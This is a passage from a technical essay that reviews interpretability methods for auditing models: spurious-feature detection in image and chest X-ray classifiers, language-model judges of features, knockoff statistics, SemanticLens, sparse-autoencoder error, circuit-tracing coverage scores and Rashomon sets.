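To show what a component responds to, the software selects the five training images of the class for which the component's contribution is highest. It also takes a plain grey image and changes it, within a fixed limit, to make the contribution as large as possible. If the result shows a feeder with no bird and the network confidently classifies it as a hummingbird, the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that classification. Generating such images requires an adversarially robust network, which is one trained to withstand tiny malicious changes to an image. In an ordinary network, the same procedure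 would produce meaningless noise.

For each class, the software considered the 128 components that varied most and kept the ten whose synthetic images gave the most confident predictions. A researcher marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions:

- The synthetic image mainly showed an object that does not belong to the class.
- The five training images consistently showed the same object.
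- Heatmaps for the component were mostly not on the class object.

This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The researcher found 337 spurious components. A second person checked them and removed any they disagreed with, leaving 322 in 233 classes.

The team confirmed the findings with real photographs from the web that showed the spurious object without the class object. Four ImageNet models, including ordinary ones, misclassified such photographs as the class. A feeder was fully visible in only 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%. The models still labelled photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees.

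Because the class score is a sum, an engineer can also remove the feeder's contribution by replacing any positive value of that component with zero. In the invented example, this lowers the score from 7 to 1. Neuhaus and colleagues found that doing this for all the spurious components made models rely less on them and barely changed test accuracy, which is further evidence that test accuracy could not have revealed the problem.

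The figure of 322 is probably too low. The second person could remove components but not add any, and the marking rule favours objects, so a colour cast or a type of lighting would be easy to miss. The definition of harm is also strict. A drain that raises the predicted risk of a collapsed lung from 20% to 45% does not count as harmful because the predicted class stays the same, but the higher figure could easily change what a doctor does next.

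### Changing one feature and watching the output

Photographs of empty bird feeders are easy to find, but for many features no such photographs exist, so software has to make them. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) describes a system called Detect that changes one feature of an artificial image at a time. It uses StyleGAN, an image generator whose settings, called channels, each tend to control one visual feature, such as the shape of a face or the height of the eyebrows.

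The main experiment tested classifiers that recognise whether a person is wearing glasses. Detect works as follows:

1. Generate a random face and record the classifier's score.
2. Estimate how sensitive the score is to each of the generator's 9,088 channels, and keep the most sensitive ones in each layer.
3. Change one channel by a fixed amount in the direction that should lower the classifier's confidence. If the score falls by more than 40%, for example from 5 to below 3, count the channel as influential.
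4. Show a vision-language model, which can process both images and text, the original face, the changed face and a map of the difference. Ask whether the change affects the glasses.
5. Repeat this for several faces and take a majority vote. If a channel is influential but does not affect the glasses, call it spurious.

Changing a feature and checking whether the model's output changes directly tests whether the model relies on that feature. The feature is spurious if changing it should never change the right answer. For example, eyebrow position is spurious for a model that detects glasses, because raising someone's eyebrows does not remove their glasses.

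Chen and colleagues compared two classifiers with almost the same accuracy. The first, a ResNet-50 network with all its layers trained on labelled faces, was 99.70% accurate. The second, SWAG, was 99.17% accurate and kept its general-purpose image layers fixed, with only the last layers trained for the task. The researchers included SWAG because it had a reputation for resisting spurious features.

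| | ResNet-50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Influential changes that affected the glasses | 329 | 55 |
| Influential changes that did not | 86 | 113 |
| Share of influential channels judged relevant | 65% | 41% |

About a fifth of the influential changes for ResNet-50 were spurious, compared with two thirds for SWAG. SWAG was sensitive to face width and lighting, while ResNet-50 was sensitive to smaller details, including eyebrow height, clothing and the style of the frames.

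The channel figures need some caution because the relevant and spurious categories overlap. For SWAG, Chen and colleagues count 39 relevant and 56 spurious channels but only 60 in total, so 35 apparently count as both. For ResNet-50, the overlap is 10 out of 94. If a channel appears to change the glasses in one face and only the lighting in another, either it controls more than one feature or the judge is inconsistent. They acknowledge that StyleGAN's channels are not perfectly separate. When a change clearly affects the glasses and slightly affects something else, they count it as relevant, so a spurious side effect can go unnoticed.

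They also ran SpRAy on the glasses task, using their own implementation because they found no official code. The eigenvalues suggested nine clusters, but the heatmaps mostly did not form separate groups on a two-dimensional map. Many clusters centred on the area around the eyes, so they did not show whether the classifier was responding to glasses or to eyebrows. Detect, by contrast, can change the eyebrows while leaving the glasses in place.

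This comparison gives limited evidence about which method is better, because nobody knew in advance which spurious patterns the glasses classifiers had learned and so nobody could count how many each method missed. SpRAy did well on source tags and padding, which are far from the object. Detect would have missed the source tag unless its generator had learned to draw one. A hospital using Detect would likewise need a generator that could add and remove a drain without altering the lung.

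It would also need a competent judge. Chen and colleagues omit the relevance step in fields that require expert knowledge, citing medicine as an example of where general vision-language models are unreliable.

### A language model as judge of X-ray features

Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire nevertheless gave a language model that job. Their experiment is a real version of the invented X-ray classifier. It uses CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, and deliberately makes the drain a perfect shortcut. Of the 1,152 training images, half show both a collapsed lung and a drain, and the other half show neither, so a model can match the labels equally well by detecting either one.

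The classifier is a single linear layer on top of RAD-DINO, an existing chest X-ray network whose weights stay fixed. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's output and kept the 120 features that best separated the two halves of the training set. They could not use statistics to tell which of these features represent the disease and which represent the drain, because in these images a feature that predicts one also predicts the other.

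They then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to rate each of the 120 features from 0 to 10, based on the five X-rays that activated the feature most, with the active areas highlighted. A score of 0 meant clear evidence of a collapsed lung, such as the lung edge or an area without the usual lung markings. Ordinary anatomy and ambiguous features belonged near 5, and a 10 meant a clearly spurious cue. Claude also had to describe each feature in a short phrase, categorize it and state its confidence.

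Claude did this under two sets of instructions:

- **The tube judge** knew that every collapsed lung in the training data came with a drain. It also rated how specifically each feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, and the researchers kept those it classed as tubes with a rating of at least 8.
- **The general judge** had to look for anything that was not itself evidence of a collapsed lung but might go along with it. Its instructions did not mention drains, and the researchers kept features with a spurious score of at least 8.

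Neither judge had access to drain labels, activation statistics or whether a feature was more common in sick or healthy patients. The tube judge flagged 24 features and the general judge flagged 38, with 18 in common. Both gave high scores to a feature for a drain crossing the lung at an angle. The general judge also flagged features for ECG leads near the shoulders, text printed on the image and the black strip at the image's lower edge.

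To check the flags against real drain labels, the researchers scored 600 other X-rays by how strongly the flagged features were active, and used the differences between high-scoring and low-scoring images to define eight directions in RAD-DINO's activations. They then measured how much of the direction found from the drain labels lay in the space spanned by these eight. On a scale where 1 means all of it, the result was 0.982 for the tube judge and 0.983 for the general judge. Eight random directions in the 768-dimensional activation space would give about 0.10.

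They also retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on those directions. The validation and test sets each had 100 patients, 25 for each combination of collapsed lung and drain. Worst-group accuracy on the test set was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Several forms of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0% when they used the judges' directions.

These results suggest that the flags captured most of what made the classifier fail, but the sample is small. In a group of 25, each patient accounts for 4 percentage points, so the gap between 33.3% and 56.0% is about six patients. Small gains over balanced training could be due to chance. An accuracy of 56% in a yes-or-no task is also barely better than guessing, so removing the shortcut did not produce a classifier that a hospital could use.

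Fel and colleagues call the process autonomous. The flagging was autonomous, but two other steps required labels showing which X-rays had drains. The researchers used a set of 600 X-rays in which half of each disease group had drains, and they chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. A hospital that didn't already suspect drains would not have the labels to do either step.

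The experiment also tests the flags as a set rather than individually. If 30 of the 38 features the general judge flagged were spurious and 8 were sound, the penalty could still have raised worst-group accuracy. A radiologist's opinion on each feature would be better evidence about individual flags.

### How many features would pass by chance?

Searching thousands of features for those that predict a label creates a multiple-testing problem. In 1,152 X-rays divided equally between sick and healthy patients, the score of a feature unconnected with the disease would vary by chance around 0.5 on the ranking scale, with a standard deviation of about 0.017. Software that kept every feature passing the usual 5% significance test would keep about 600 of the 12,288 even if none were connected with the disease.

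A stricter cut-off reduces this number. Fewer than one feature would be expected to land more than four standard deviations from 0.5 (below 0.43 or above 0.57). This cut-off works well when real associations are strong, as they are for drains in the CheXpert experiment, but it also discards weak ones.

The alternative is to accept some false discoveries and limit their share of all discoveries. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this for SAE features using knockoffs, a method that Barber and Candès introduced in 2015. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features as the original but contains no extra information about the label.

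1. Make a knockoff of every feature.
2. Train a simple classifier to predict the label from the real features and the knockoffs together.
3. For each feature $j$, subtract the size of the knockoff's weight from the size of the real feature's weight:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

4. Keep the features with $W_j \ge t$, where $t$ is the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

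The method works because a useless feature is no better than its knockoff, so its $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. Suppose 50 features have $W_j$ of at least 0.2 and 4 have −0.2 or less. The ratio is $(1+4)/50 = 0.1$, which is just low enough for a target of $q = 0.1$.

Enkhbayar tried this on an SAE for the small language model Pythia-70M, using 4,096 excerpts from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method needs more examples than features, so he kept only the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 features. With a target of 10%, the method selected 129 of these at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a value of −0.158 or less.

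The 10% limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so more than 10% of these particular 129 features could be false, although Enkhbayar suggests otherwise at one point. The method does not limit how many real features it misses, so it does not support his conclusion that the other 75% carry no signal relevant to the task. He also treats the most negative features as actively misleading, although under the method's assumptions useless features produce negative values by chance.

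The guarantee also depends on realistic knockoffs. Enkhbayar drew his from a Gaussian distribution, but SAE features are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of his top ten features was active on only about 5% of inputs. A Gaussian copy of such a feature looks quite different from the original, so the true share of false discoveries could exceed 10%. Keeping only the most active features also excludes rare ones.

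Knockoffs guard against features that seem to predict the label only by luck, which is a different error from the ones the other methods address. The drain feature in CheXpert predicts the label very well, so it would probably pass with one of the highest scores. Passing also does not establish that a model relies on the feature, because the procedure predicts the label from the features without using the model's output. An inspector could replace the label with the model's prediction to find which features carry information about what the model does, and then confirm reliance by ablation.

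### Who decides what is spurious?

A formula can set a limit on false discoveries, but it can't determine whether a real association is unjustified. In each of these methods, a person makes that judgment, or a language model makes it by following instructions that a person wrote.

A judge given a list of suspected shortcuts tends to find what is on the list. In the CheXpert experiment, the tube judge's instructions gave it no reason to label ECG leads as tubes. Its 24 features would also have been little use if the hospital's shortcut had been text printed by the machine in intensive care. The general judge found more kinds of problem, but its instructions also listed possible problems, including medical devices, image borders, text and patient positioning. Its success with drains is therefore weaker evidence that a language model can find a shortcut nobody has thought of.

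Without a list, the judge must rely on its existing knowledge of the subject, and it may reject a sound pattern for being unfamiliar. If a judge had checked whether each unit in Attia and colleagues' ECG network marked a sign of weak pumping that doctors recognise, it could well have flagged the most useful units. The same may be true of pattern C, the nameless mixture of image qualities in the invented classifier.

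The scale used for CheXpert also creates the opposite risk. Ambiguous features should score near 5, and the researchers kept only features that scored at least 8. If the judge followed its instructions, pattern C would score about 5 and the researchers would discard it, even if it tracked one particular scanner. A lower threshold would keep pattern C, but also many features for ribs and hearts.

Chen and colleagues ask whether the right answer would change if only a given feature changed, which makes it less subjective to judge whether a pattern is justified. A photo of an empty feeder does not show a hummingbird, and a collapsed lung is still collapsed if someone edits the chest drain out of the image. But this test works only for features that people can recognise, because nobody can say whether changing pattern C should change the diagnosis without knowing what pattern C is.

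Everyone can recognise frame style, but it is hard to decide whether a model is justified in using it. Chen and colleagues count it as spurious because thick and thin frames are both glasses. But thick frames are easier to see, and a careful person might also be less sure about thin, rimless ones in a blurred photograph. Neuhaus and colleagues make a similar allowance for context, which also makes people more confident in what they see. It may be reasonable for a model to become slightly less confident because of such a feature, but not to change its answer.

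A judge looking at highlighted images can apply only one of the four tests of defensibility, whether subject knowledge supports the pattern. A flag is therefore best treated as a reason to investigate. Investigation could begin with the 26 of 120 features on which the two CheXpert judges disagreed. Only the tube judge flagged 6 of these, and only the general judge flagged the other 20. At five minutes each, a radiologist could review all 26 in just over two hours.

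## A scan that scores both, and a verdict on the whole model

Most of the methods so far score a unit either on how easy it is to understand or on whether a decision should depend on it. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does both for image models. SemanticLens turns every unit into a vector whose position reflects what the unit responds to, then compares vectors to score clarity and check for spurious patterns.

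### From a unit to a vector

The vectors come from a foundation model, usually a version of CLIP. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, trained together so that a photograph and a fitting caption get similar vectors. SemanticLens processes each unit in four steps:

1. Run a collection of images through the model under inspection and keep the ones that activate the unit most. Dreyer and colleagues used 30 per unit for ImageNet.
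2. Crop each image to the part the unit responds to. The software finds this part with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that works for single units.
3. Put each crop $x$ through the foundation model $\mathcal{F}$ to get a vector.
4. Average the vectors. If $\mathcal{E}_k$ is the set of crops for unit $k$, the unit's position is

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{E}_k} \mathcal{F}(x)$$

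An inspector can then search the model by typing a phrase. The text network turns the phrase into a vector $c$, and the software calculates its cosine similarity to each unit. It subtracts the similarity of an empty text $\varnothing$, because any text may resemble an image a little:

$$a_k(c) = \cos(c, \vartheta_k) - \cos(\varnothing, \vartheta_k)$$

Dreyer and colleagues searched for "person" in a ResNet50v2 network trained on ImageNet. One of the best matches was a neuron for dark skin, which contributed to the class "steel drum". They also found that some concepts had no neuron, such as the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford.

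The labels depend on how each concept is worded. In the researchers' own labelling test, where higher is better, putting "photograph of a" before the concept raised the score from 0.497 to 0.542. CLIP-Dissect, an older method, reached 0.588 with its best settings.

### Clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy

Clarity is the average similarity between a unit's top images. For $n$ images with vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$,

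$$I_{\text{clarity}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

Suppose a unit's top three images have the vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0, 1)$. Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, but the calculation is the same. The three pairs have cosines of 0.8, 0.6 and 0, so clarity is $1.4/3 \approx 0.47$. If the third vector were $(0.96, 0.28)$, much closer to the other two, clarity would be 0.90.

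To measure polysemanticity, the software sorts the images into two clusters, adds up the vectors in each, and subtracts the cosine between the two sums from 1:

$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1 - \cos\Big(\sum_{v \in V^{(1)}} v,\ \sum_{v \in V^{(2)}} v\Big)$$

In the first example, the first two images form one cluster and the third forms the other. The cluster sums are $(1.8, 0.6)$ and $(0, 1)$, which have a cosine of 0.32, so polysemanticity is 0.68. In the clearer example, polysemanticity is 0.12.

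The two scores are best read together. If ten of a unit's 20 top images show one thing and the other ten show something unrelated, the unit could have a polysemanticity of 1 and a clarity of 0.47. If all 20 images were unrelated to each other, polysemanticity would also be close to 1, but clarity would be close to 0. An inspector could describe the first unit with two phrases but might not be able to describe the second at all.

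Redundancy applies to a set of $m$ units. For each unit, the software finds the most similar other unit, and then averages these similarities:

$$I_{\text{red}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_k \max_{j \ne k} \cos(\vartheta_k, \vartheta_j)$$

Two units with similar meanings can still have different functions. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of stripes on a zebra and stripes on a fish, which a classifier may need to distinguish.

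They compared the scores with human judgements in three online studies. Participants rated how clear a set of images was, counted the themes in a set, or picked the odd one out of three sets, two of which came from the same neuron. The scores correlated with the human answers at more than 0.74. In the odd-one-out task, people were right 85.6% of the time and the software more than 97%.

These correlations are probably somewhat inflated. Only 218 of 306 sets of answers passed the quality checks, and one check removed participants whose confidence did not fall as expected when the images were more alike. The participants also judged the same kind of top images that the software scored. The studies therefore show that the software's scores for such images are similar to people's judgments, but not that people could predict the unit's ordinary activity.

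### The audit

For the part that concerns defensibility, somebody lists concepts the decision should depend on and concepts it shouldn't. The software calculates each unit's best match on each list, after subtracting the match with the empty text. In the invented X-ray classifier, the results might look like this, with a similarity of 0.20 to the empty text for every unit:

| Unit | Best match among valid concepts | Best match among spurious concepts | Result |
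|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | "lung edge", 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | "chest drain", −0.03 | Valid |
| Pattern B | "lung edge", −0.02 | "chest drain", 0.31 − 0.20 = 0.11 | Spurious |
| Pattern C | "lung edge", −0.01 | "text on image", −0.02 | Unexpected |

The software also calculates each unit's share of the relevance behind a prediction, and the audit reports the unit's highest share across the test images of the class. A spurious unit that hardly affects the class therefore gets little attention.

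Dreyer and colleagues demonstrated the audit on the ImageNet class "ox". Their valid concepts included curved horns and a wide muzzle. Some important neurons at first matched none of their labels. When the researchers looked at the images, they found neurons for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people. Many of the ox photographs show farmers ploughing. The "unexpected" category can reveal a fault that nobody thought to list, but a person still has to recognise it.

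The researchers then generated images of these things without an ox and compared the network's "ox" scores with its scores for real ox photographs. When each image contained one spurious concept, the scores separated the two groups almost completely (AUC above 0.98). When the images combined several, showing an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for over half of them. One cue alone had little influence, but several together could have nearly the same effect as an ox.

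In an audit of 26 other classes, no class relied only on valid concepts. For example, the network used snow to recognize shovels and children to recognize screwdrivers. But the lists of valid concepts treated context inconsistently. "Running through snow" was valid for red foxes and "open water view" was valid for piers, but snow was invalid for shovels. The finding that the network uses some context for every class is convincing, but how much of that use counts as a fault depends on who wrote the list.

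### Skin cancer and the ABCDE rule

Medicine sometimes has a better list of concepts. Dermatologists look for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with the ABCDE rule: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving. Dreyer and colleagues wrote phrases for each letter, such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil", and listed spurious concepts reported in earlier studies, including rulers, hairs and plasters. They used a CLIP model trained on skin images to audit a VGG-16 network that distinguished melanoma from other skin conditions.

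The network had neurons for several signs in the rule, and also for plasters, reddish skin and measuring scales. Plasters and reddish skin counted strongly towards "not melanoma", while measuring scales counted slightly more towards melanoma. The test images included no melanomas with plasters or reddish skin, so treating a plaster as a sign of safety would not lower a network's score on this test. In practice, it could cause the network to miss a melanoma next to a plaster.

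The units fit the rule less closely for the last letter. "Evolving" means that a mole changes over time, which a single photograph can't show. The phrases for this letter included "growing" and "changing", as well as visible signs such as "crusty surface".

The researchers tried removing 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output and, separately, retraining the network after discarding affected images and pasting artefacts onto others at random. Both repairs raised accuracy on clean images, in the best case from 71.4% to 72.8% for melanoma. The test set had only 2,533 images, most of them not melanomas, so this gain could be due to chance.

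Adding artefacts to clean images was more informative. Even with the 40 neurons removed, a red tint reduced accuracy on non-melanoma cases by over 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive. The flagged neurons were evidently only part of the fault, and the rest was probably spread over neurons whose top images showed something else. An inspector who checked only the flagged units would have wrongly concluded that the network was repaired.

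### From units to a verdict

A hospital has to accept or reject a whole model, so someone has to combine the unit scores. Dreyer and colleagues averaged theirs to compare architectures. Among well-known networks trained on ImageNet, ResNets had clearer units than vision transformers. The small ResNet18 had more polysemantic units, while the larger ResNet101 had more redundant ones. They also give figures for four networks trained on a small part of ImageNet:

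| Network | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 45.0% | 91.9% | 84.3% |
| ResNet50 | 47.1% | 89.6% | 88.9% |
| VGG-13 | 41.8% | 83.3% | 81.6% |
| VGG-13 with batch normalization | 35.5% | 84.7% | 79.1% |

ResNet50's units are the clearest but also the most redundant, so no network is best on every measure. Dreyer and colleagues also found that better-performing, wider networks tended to match valid concepts more closely. This seems to conflict with Zimmermann and colleagues, who found lower interpretability scores for more accurate models. But they scored units throughout each network, while Dreyer and colleagues mostly looked at the last layers, where units tend to be specific to one class.

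A plain average has a worse problem, because it can hide a serious fault. Suppose the X-ray classifier has 100 units, and each gets a defensibility score from 0 to 1. Ninety units belong to pattern A, one to pattern B and nine to pattern C. An inspector measures by ablation how much of the output depends on each pattern, in X-rays with and without a drain:

| Pattern | Units | Defensibility | Share of reliance, no drain | Share of reliance, drain |
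|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (lung edge) | 90 | 0.95 | 90% | 15% |
| B (chest drain) | 1 | 0.05 | 0% | 80% |
| C (nameless) | 9 | 0.50 | 10% | 5% |

The plain average over units is 0.90. Weighted by reliance, the score is also about 0.90 for X-rays without a drain, but only 0.21 for X-rays with one.

The software has to calculate a weighted score separately for each X-ray or group of X-rays. If only 5% of the X-rays show a drain, averaging the weighted scores over all of them gives 0.87, which hides the fault almost as well as the plain average. An inspector can avoid this without drain labels by having the software score each X-ray separately and show the lowest-scoring 5% to a radiologist, who would see a drain in each.

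SemanticLens avoids the dilution by using each unit's highest relevance on any image, which would be at least 80% for the drain unit. This causes more false alarms, because a unit that mattered in one odd image looks as important as one that matters regularly. The method can also miss a fault divided among many units. In the ox audit, the researchers dropped neurons whose share of the relevance never reached 2.8%. If 40 near-identical units each had 2% of the relevance for drains, this filter would remove all of them. Grouping units with similar vectors before weighting would prevent that.

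Ablating units one at a time can also mislead. If an X-ray shows both a drain and a clear lung edge, the classifier may stay confident when only one of these patterns is removed. Each then seems unimportant until the inspector removes both.

Pattern C's score of 0.50 is also misleading. It means nobody knows whether the pattern is sound, but averaging treats it as half a fault. Reporting the shares separately is more honest. For X-rays with a drain, 15% of the model's reliance is on a valid pattern, 80% on a spurious one and 5% on an unexplained one.

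### What the dictionary leaves out

These shares are valid only if the units account for everything the model does. A layer's neurons contain all of its activity, but the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) leave out the reconstruction error, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$.

Researchers usually report its size in two ways. The fraction of variance unexplained compares the error with the total variation of the activations around their mean $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

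$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}$$

Loss recovered measures how much the error matters for the output. Researchers run the model normally, with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and with the activation ablated:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

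If the three losses are 2.0, 2.2 and 7.0, the SAE recovers $4.8/5.0 = 96\%$. This figure can overstate how complete the reconstruction is, because ablating a whole layer is so destructive that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. In the GPT-4 experiment described earlier, inserting an SAE raised the loss by as much as losing 90% of the training compute would.

A larger dictionary may not solve the problem. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the errors of SAEs for three language models, using about 247,000 activations. The paper first tested how well a linear formula could predict the error from the activation. For example, if an SAE lacks a feature for drains, the missing part always points in the drain direction, and a linear formula can recover it. The formula accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variation in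 the error, depending on the SAE.

The remainder, which they call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew in the middle layers they studied most closely, provided the number of active features stayed the same. In other layers it shrank somewhat. The researchers also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left more variance unexplained than the other (59% against 54%), and its features had explanation scores about 5 points lower. Still, the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise, because it affected the model's loss about as much as its size would suggest.

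Engels and colleagues infer that nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features, and that making SAEs bigger may never remove it. They are extrapolating from existing dictionaries, and a different kind of dictionary might do better. They also found that large SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as small ones, so an inspector could use a small SAE to identify inputs that a bigger scan will probably cover badly.

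### Error nodes and the replacement score

The error in one layer also feeds into the next, so a scan of a whole model must measure coverage from input to output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed two such measures in *Circuit Tracing*. They replaced a language model's neurons with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE rebuilds an activation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to all later layers.

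For an 18-layer model, their largest transcoder had 10 million features. The resulting replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure.

To study one prompt, the researchers add the missing activity back in, which makes the output identical to the original model's. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same approach, notes that these corrections are specific to one input, so the match does not carry over to other inputs. The researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how the prompt's tokens influence features and how those features influence each other and the output. Each correction appears as an error node that influences other nodes, but the graph does not explain where the correction came from.

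Two scores summarise how much of the graph consists of explained steps, as *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them:

- **Replacement** is the share of the influence on the output that runs from the input tokens through features all the way.
- **Completeness** is the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over nodes, with more weight for nodes that affect the output more.

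Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The token then accounts for $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$ of the influence on the output, so the replacement score is 0.40. The completeness score gives the output a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, which works out to $(1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5)/1.8 \approx 0.67$. Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit for influence that starts at an error node but reaches the output through a feature, which replacement counts as unexplained.

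On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With separate transcoders for each layer, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37. Removing nodes to make a graph readable lowers the scores further. On another prompt, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55 reduced its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

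Coverage can be worst on the inputs an inspector most needs to understand, and an average over ordinary text would not reveal this. In one test, someone asked the model for software that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

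Even perfect scores would not make the graphs a complete account of the model. The graphs take the model's attention as given, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model had copied the letter B from the right option, but not how it had recognised 1945 as the right answer. The features may also work differently from the neurons they replace. When the researchers disturbed both versions of the model in the same way, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers.

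### Recent figures, and what to do with the remainder

Some small models have higher coverage scores in 2026. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents open-source software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The same transcoders explain only 70–80% of the variance, so a developer who quoted completeness alone would make the unexplained part look much smaller.

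The scores also depend on input length. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* tested 300 conversations of two, four and six turns, and both scores rose with length. This may be because longer conversations spread the computation over more features, but the paper does not settle this. Until the cause is known, coverage scores are only comparable for inputs of similar length.

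An explanation with better coverage can also be more complex. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoders to image generators, including FLUX.1[dev] and SD3.5-medium. For the part of the network that processes the image, the error was 0.04–0.23 of the total in FLUX.1[dev] and 0.013–0.062 in SD3.5-medium. But the SD3.5-medium transcoders had 867 to 2,986 active features per token, compared with 137 to 584 for FLUX.1[dev]. An inspector of SD3.5-medium would therefore have less unexplained activity but several times as many features to understand.

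A scan should therefore report the remainder next to its unit scores and include it in the verdict. Suppose that for some group of X-rays, 60% of the classifier's reliance is on valid features, 5% on spurious ones and 5% on unexpected ones, and the remaining 30% is on activity that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Reliance on unjustified patterns could be from 5% to 40%. A hospital with a limit of 10% could not approve the model on this evidence, even if the individual features were clear.

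Reporting the range also makes the scan harder to game. A developer could raise the average clarity by dropping the unexpected features from the dictionary, but those features' 5% would move into the remainder, and the upper limit would still be 40%.

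## Choosing among trained models by their scores

A hospital or bank that can scan one model can scan several and use the results to choose among them. This selection happens after training and doesn't change the models. It is possible because training rarely produces one model that is clearly best, as the retraining experiments by D'Amour and colleagues showed.

### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many almost equally good models the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, define the set of good models formally. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Let $\hat L(f)$ be the loss of model $f$ on the available data, for example its error rate, and let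 $\hat f$ be the model with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set for a margin $\theta$ is

$$\hat R(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta \}$$

If the best model gets 18% of cases wrong and the margin is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class with an error of at most 19%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set.

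Finding an accurate simple model can take a great deal of computing, so developers often don't try. Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue that they can often tell beforehand whether the search is worthwhile:

1. For many datasets, the Rashomon set is large.
2. Simple models are spread throughout the class, so a complicated model usually has a simple one nearby that makes similar predictions.
3. A large set therefore probably contains a simple model.

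The argument depends heavily on step 2. With suitable assumptions about how well simple models approximate complicated ones, the researchers can prove that an accurate simple model exists. The size of the set of models alone proves little, because shuffling the neurons in a layer of a network rearranges its weights without changing the function it computes. A set could therefore contain a huge number of networks that all make identical predictions.

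They also suggest an easy check. If several different learning methods reach similar accuracy without overfitting, the set may be large, and searching for a simple model may be worthwhile. The check is informative only if the methods differ substantially. Equal accuracy among ten large neural networks is little evidence of whether a short decision tree could match them.

### Noisy labels favour simple models

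Some outcomes are hard to predict from any data. Whether a borrower defaults may depend on an illness or a lost job that happens after the loan. Suppose each label in a dataset is flipped with probability $\rho$. A model with error $L$ on the unflipped labels then has an expected error of

$$\rho + (1 - 2\rho)L$$

With $\rho = 0.25$, models with errors of 4% and 8% would appear to have errors of 27% and 29%. The gap between them has halved, so more models fit inside a fixed margin.

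Noise also changes which model scores best. Suppose a developer adds a penalty $\lambda$ to the error for each leaf of a tree. Dividing the total by $1 - 2\rho$ shows that noisy labels have the same effect, on average, as clean labels with a penalty of $\lambda/(1-2\rho)$ per leaf, which is twice the original penalty at 25% noise. *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning* (Boner, Chen and colleagues) proves this equivalence.

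Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace a longer route from noise to simple models:

1. Noise makes the loss vary more from case to case. For a model with 10% error, 20% noise raises the variance from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. Higher variance tends to widen the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data.
3. Analysts notice the gap when they validate the model, and switch to a simpler class.
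4. A larger share of the simpler class is good, so an even simpler good model may be among them.

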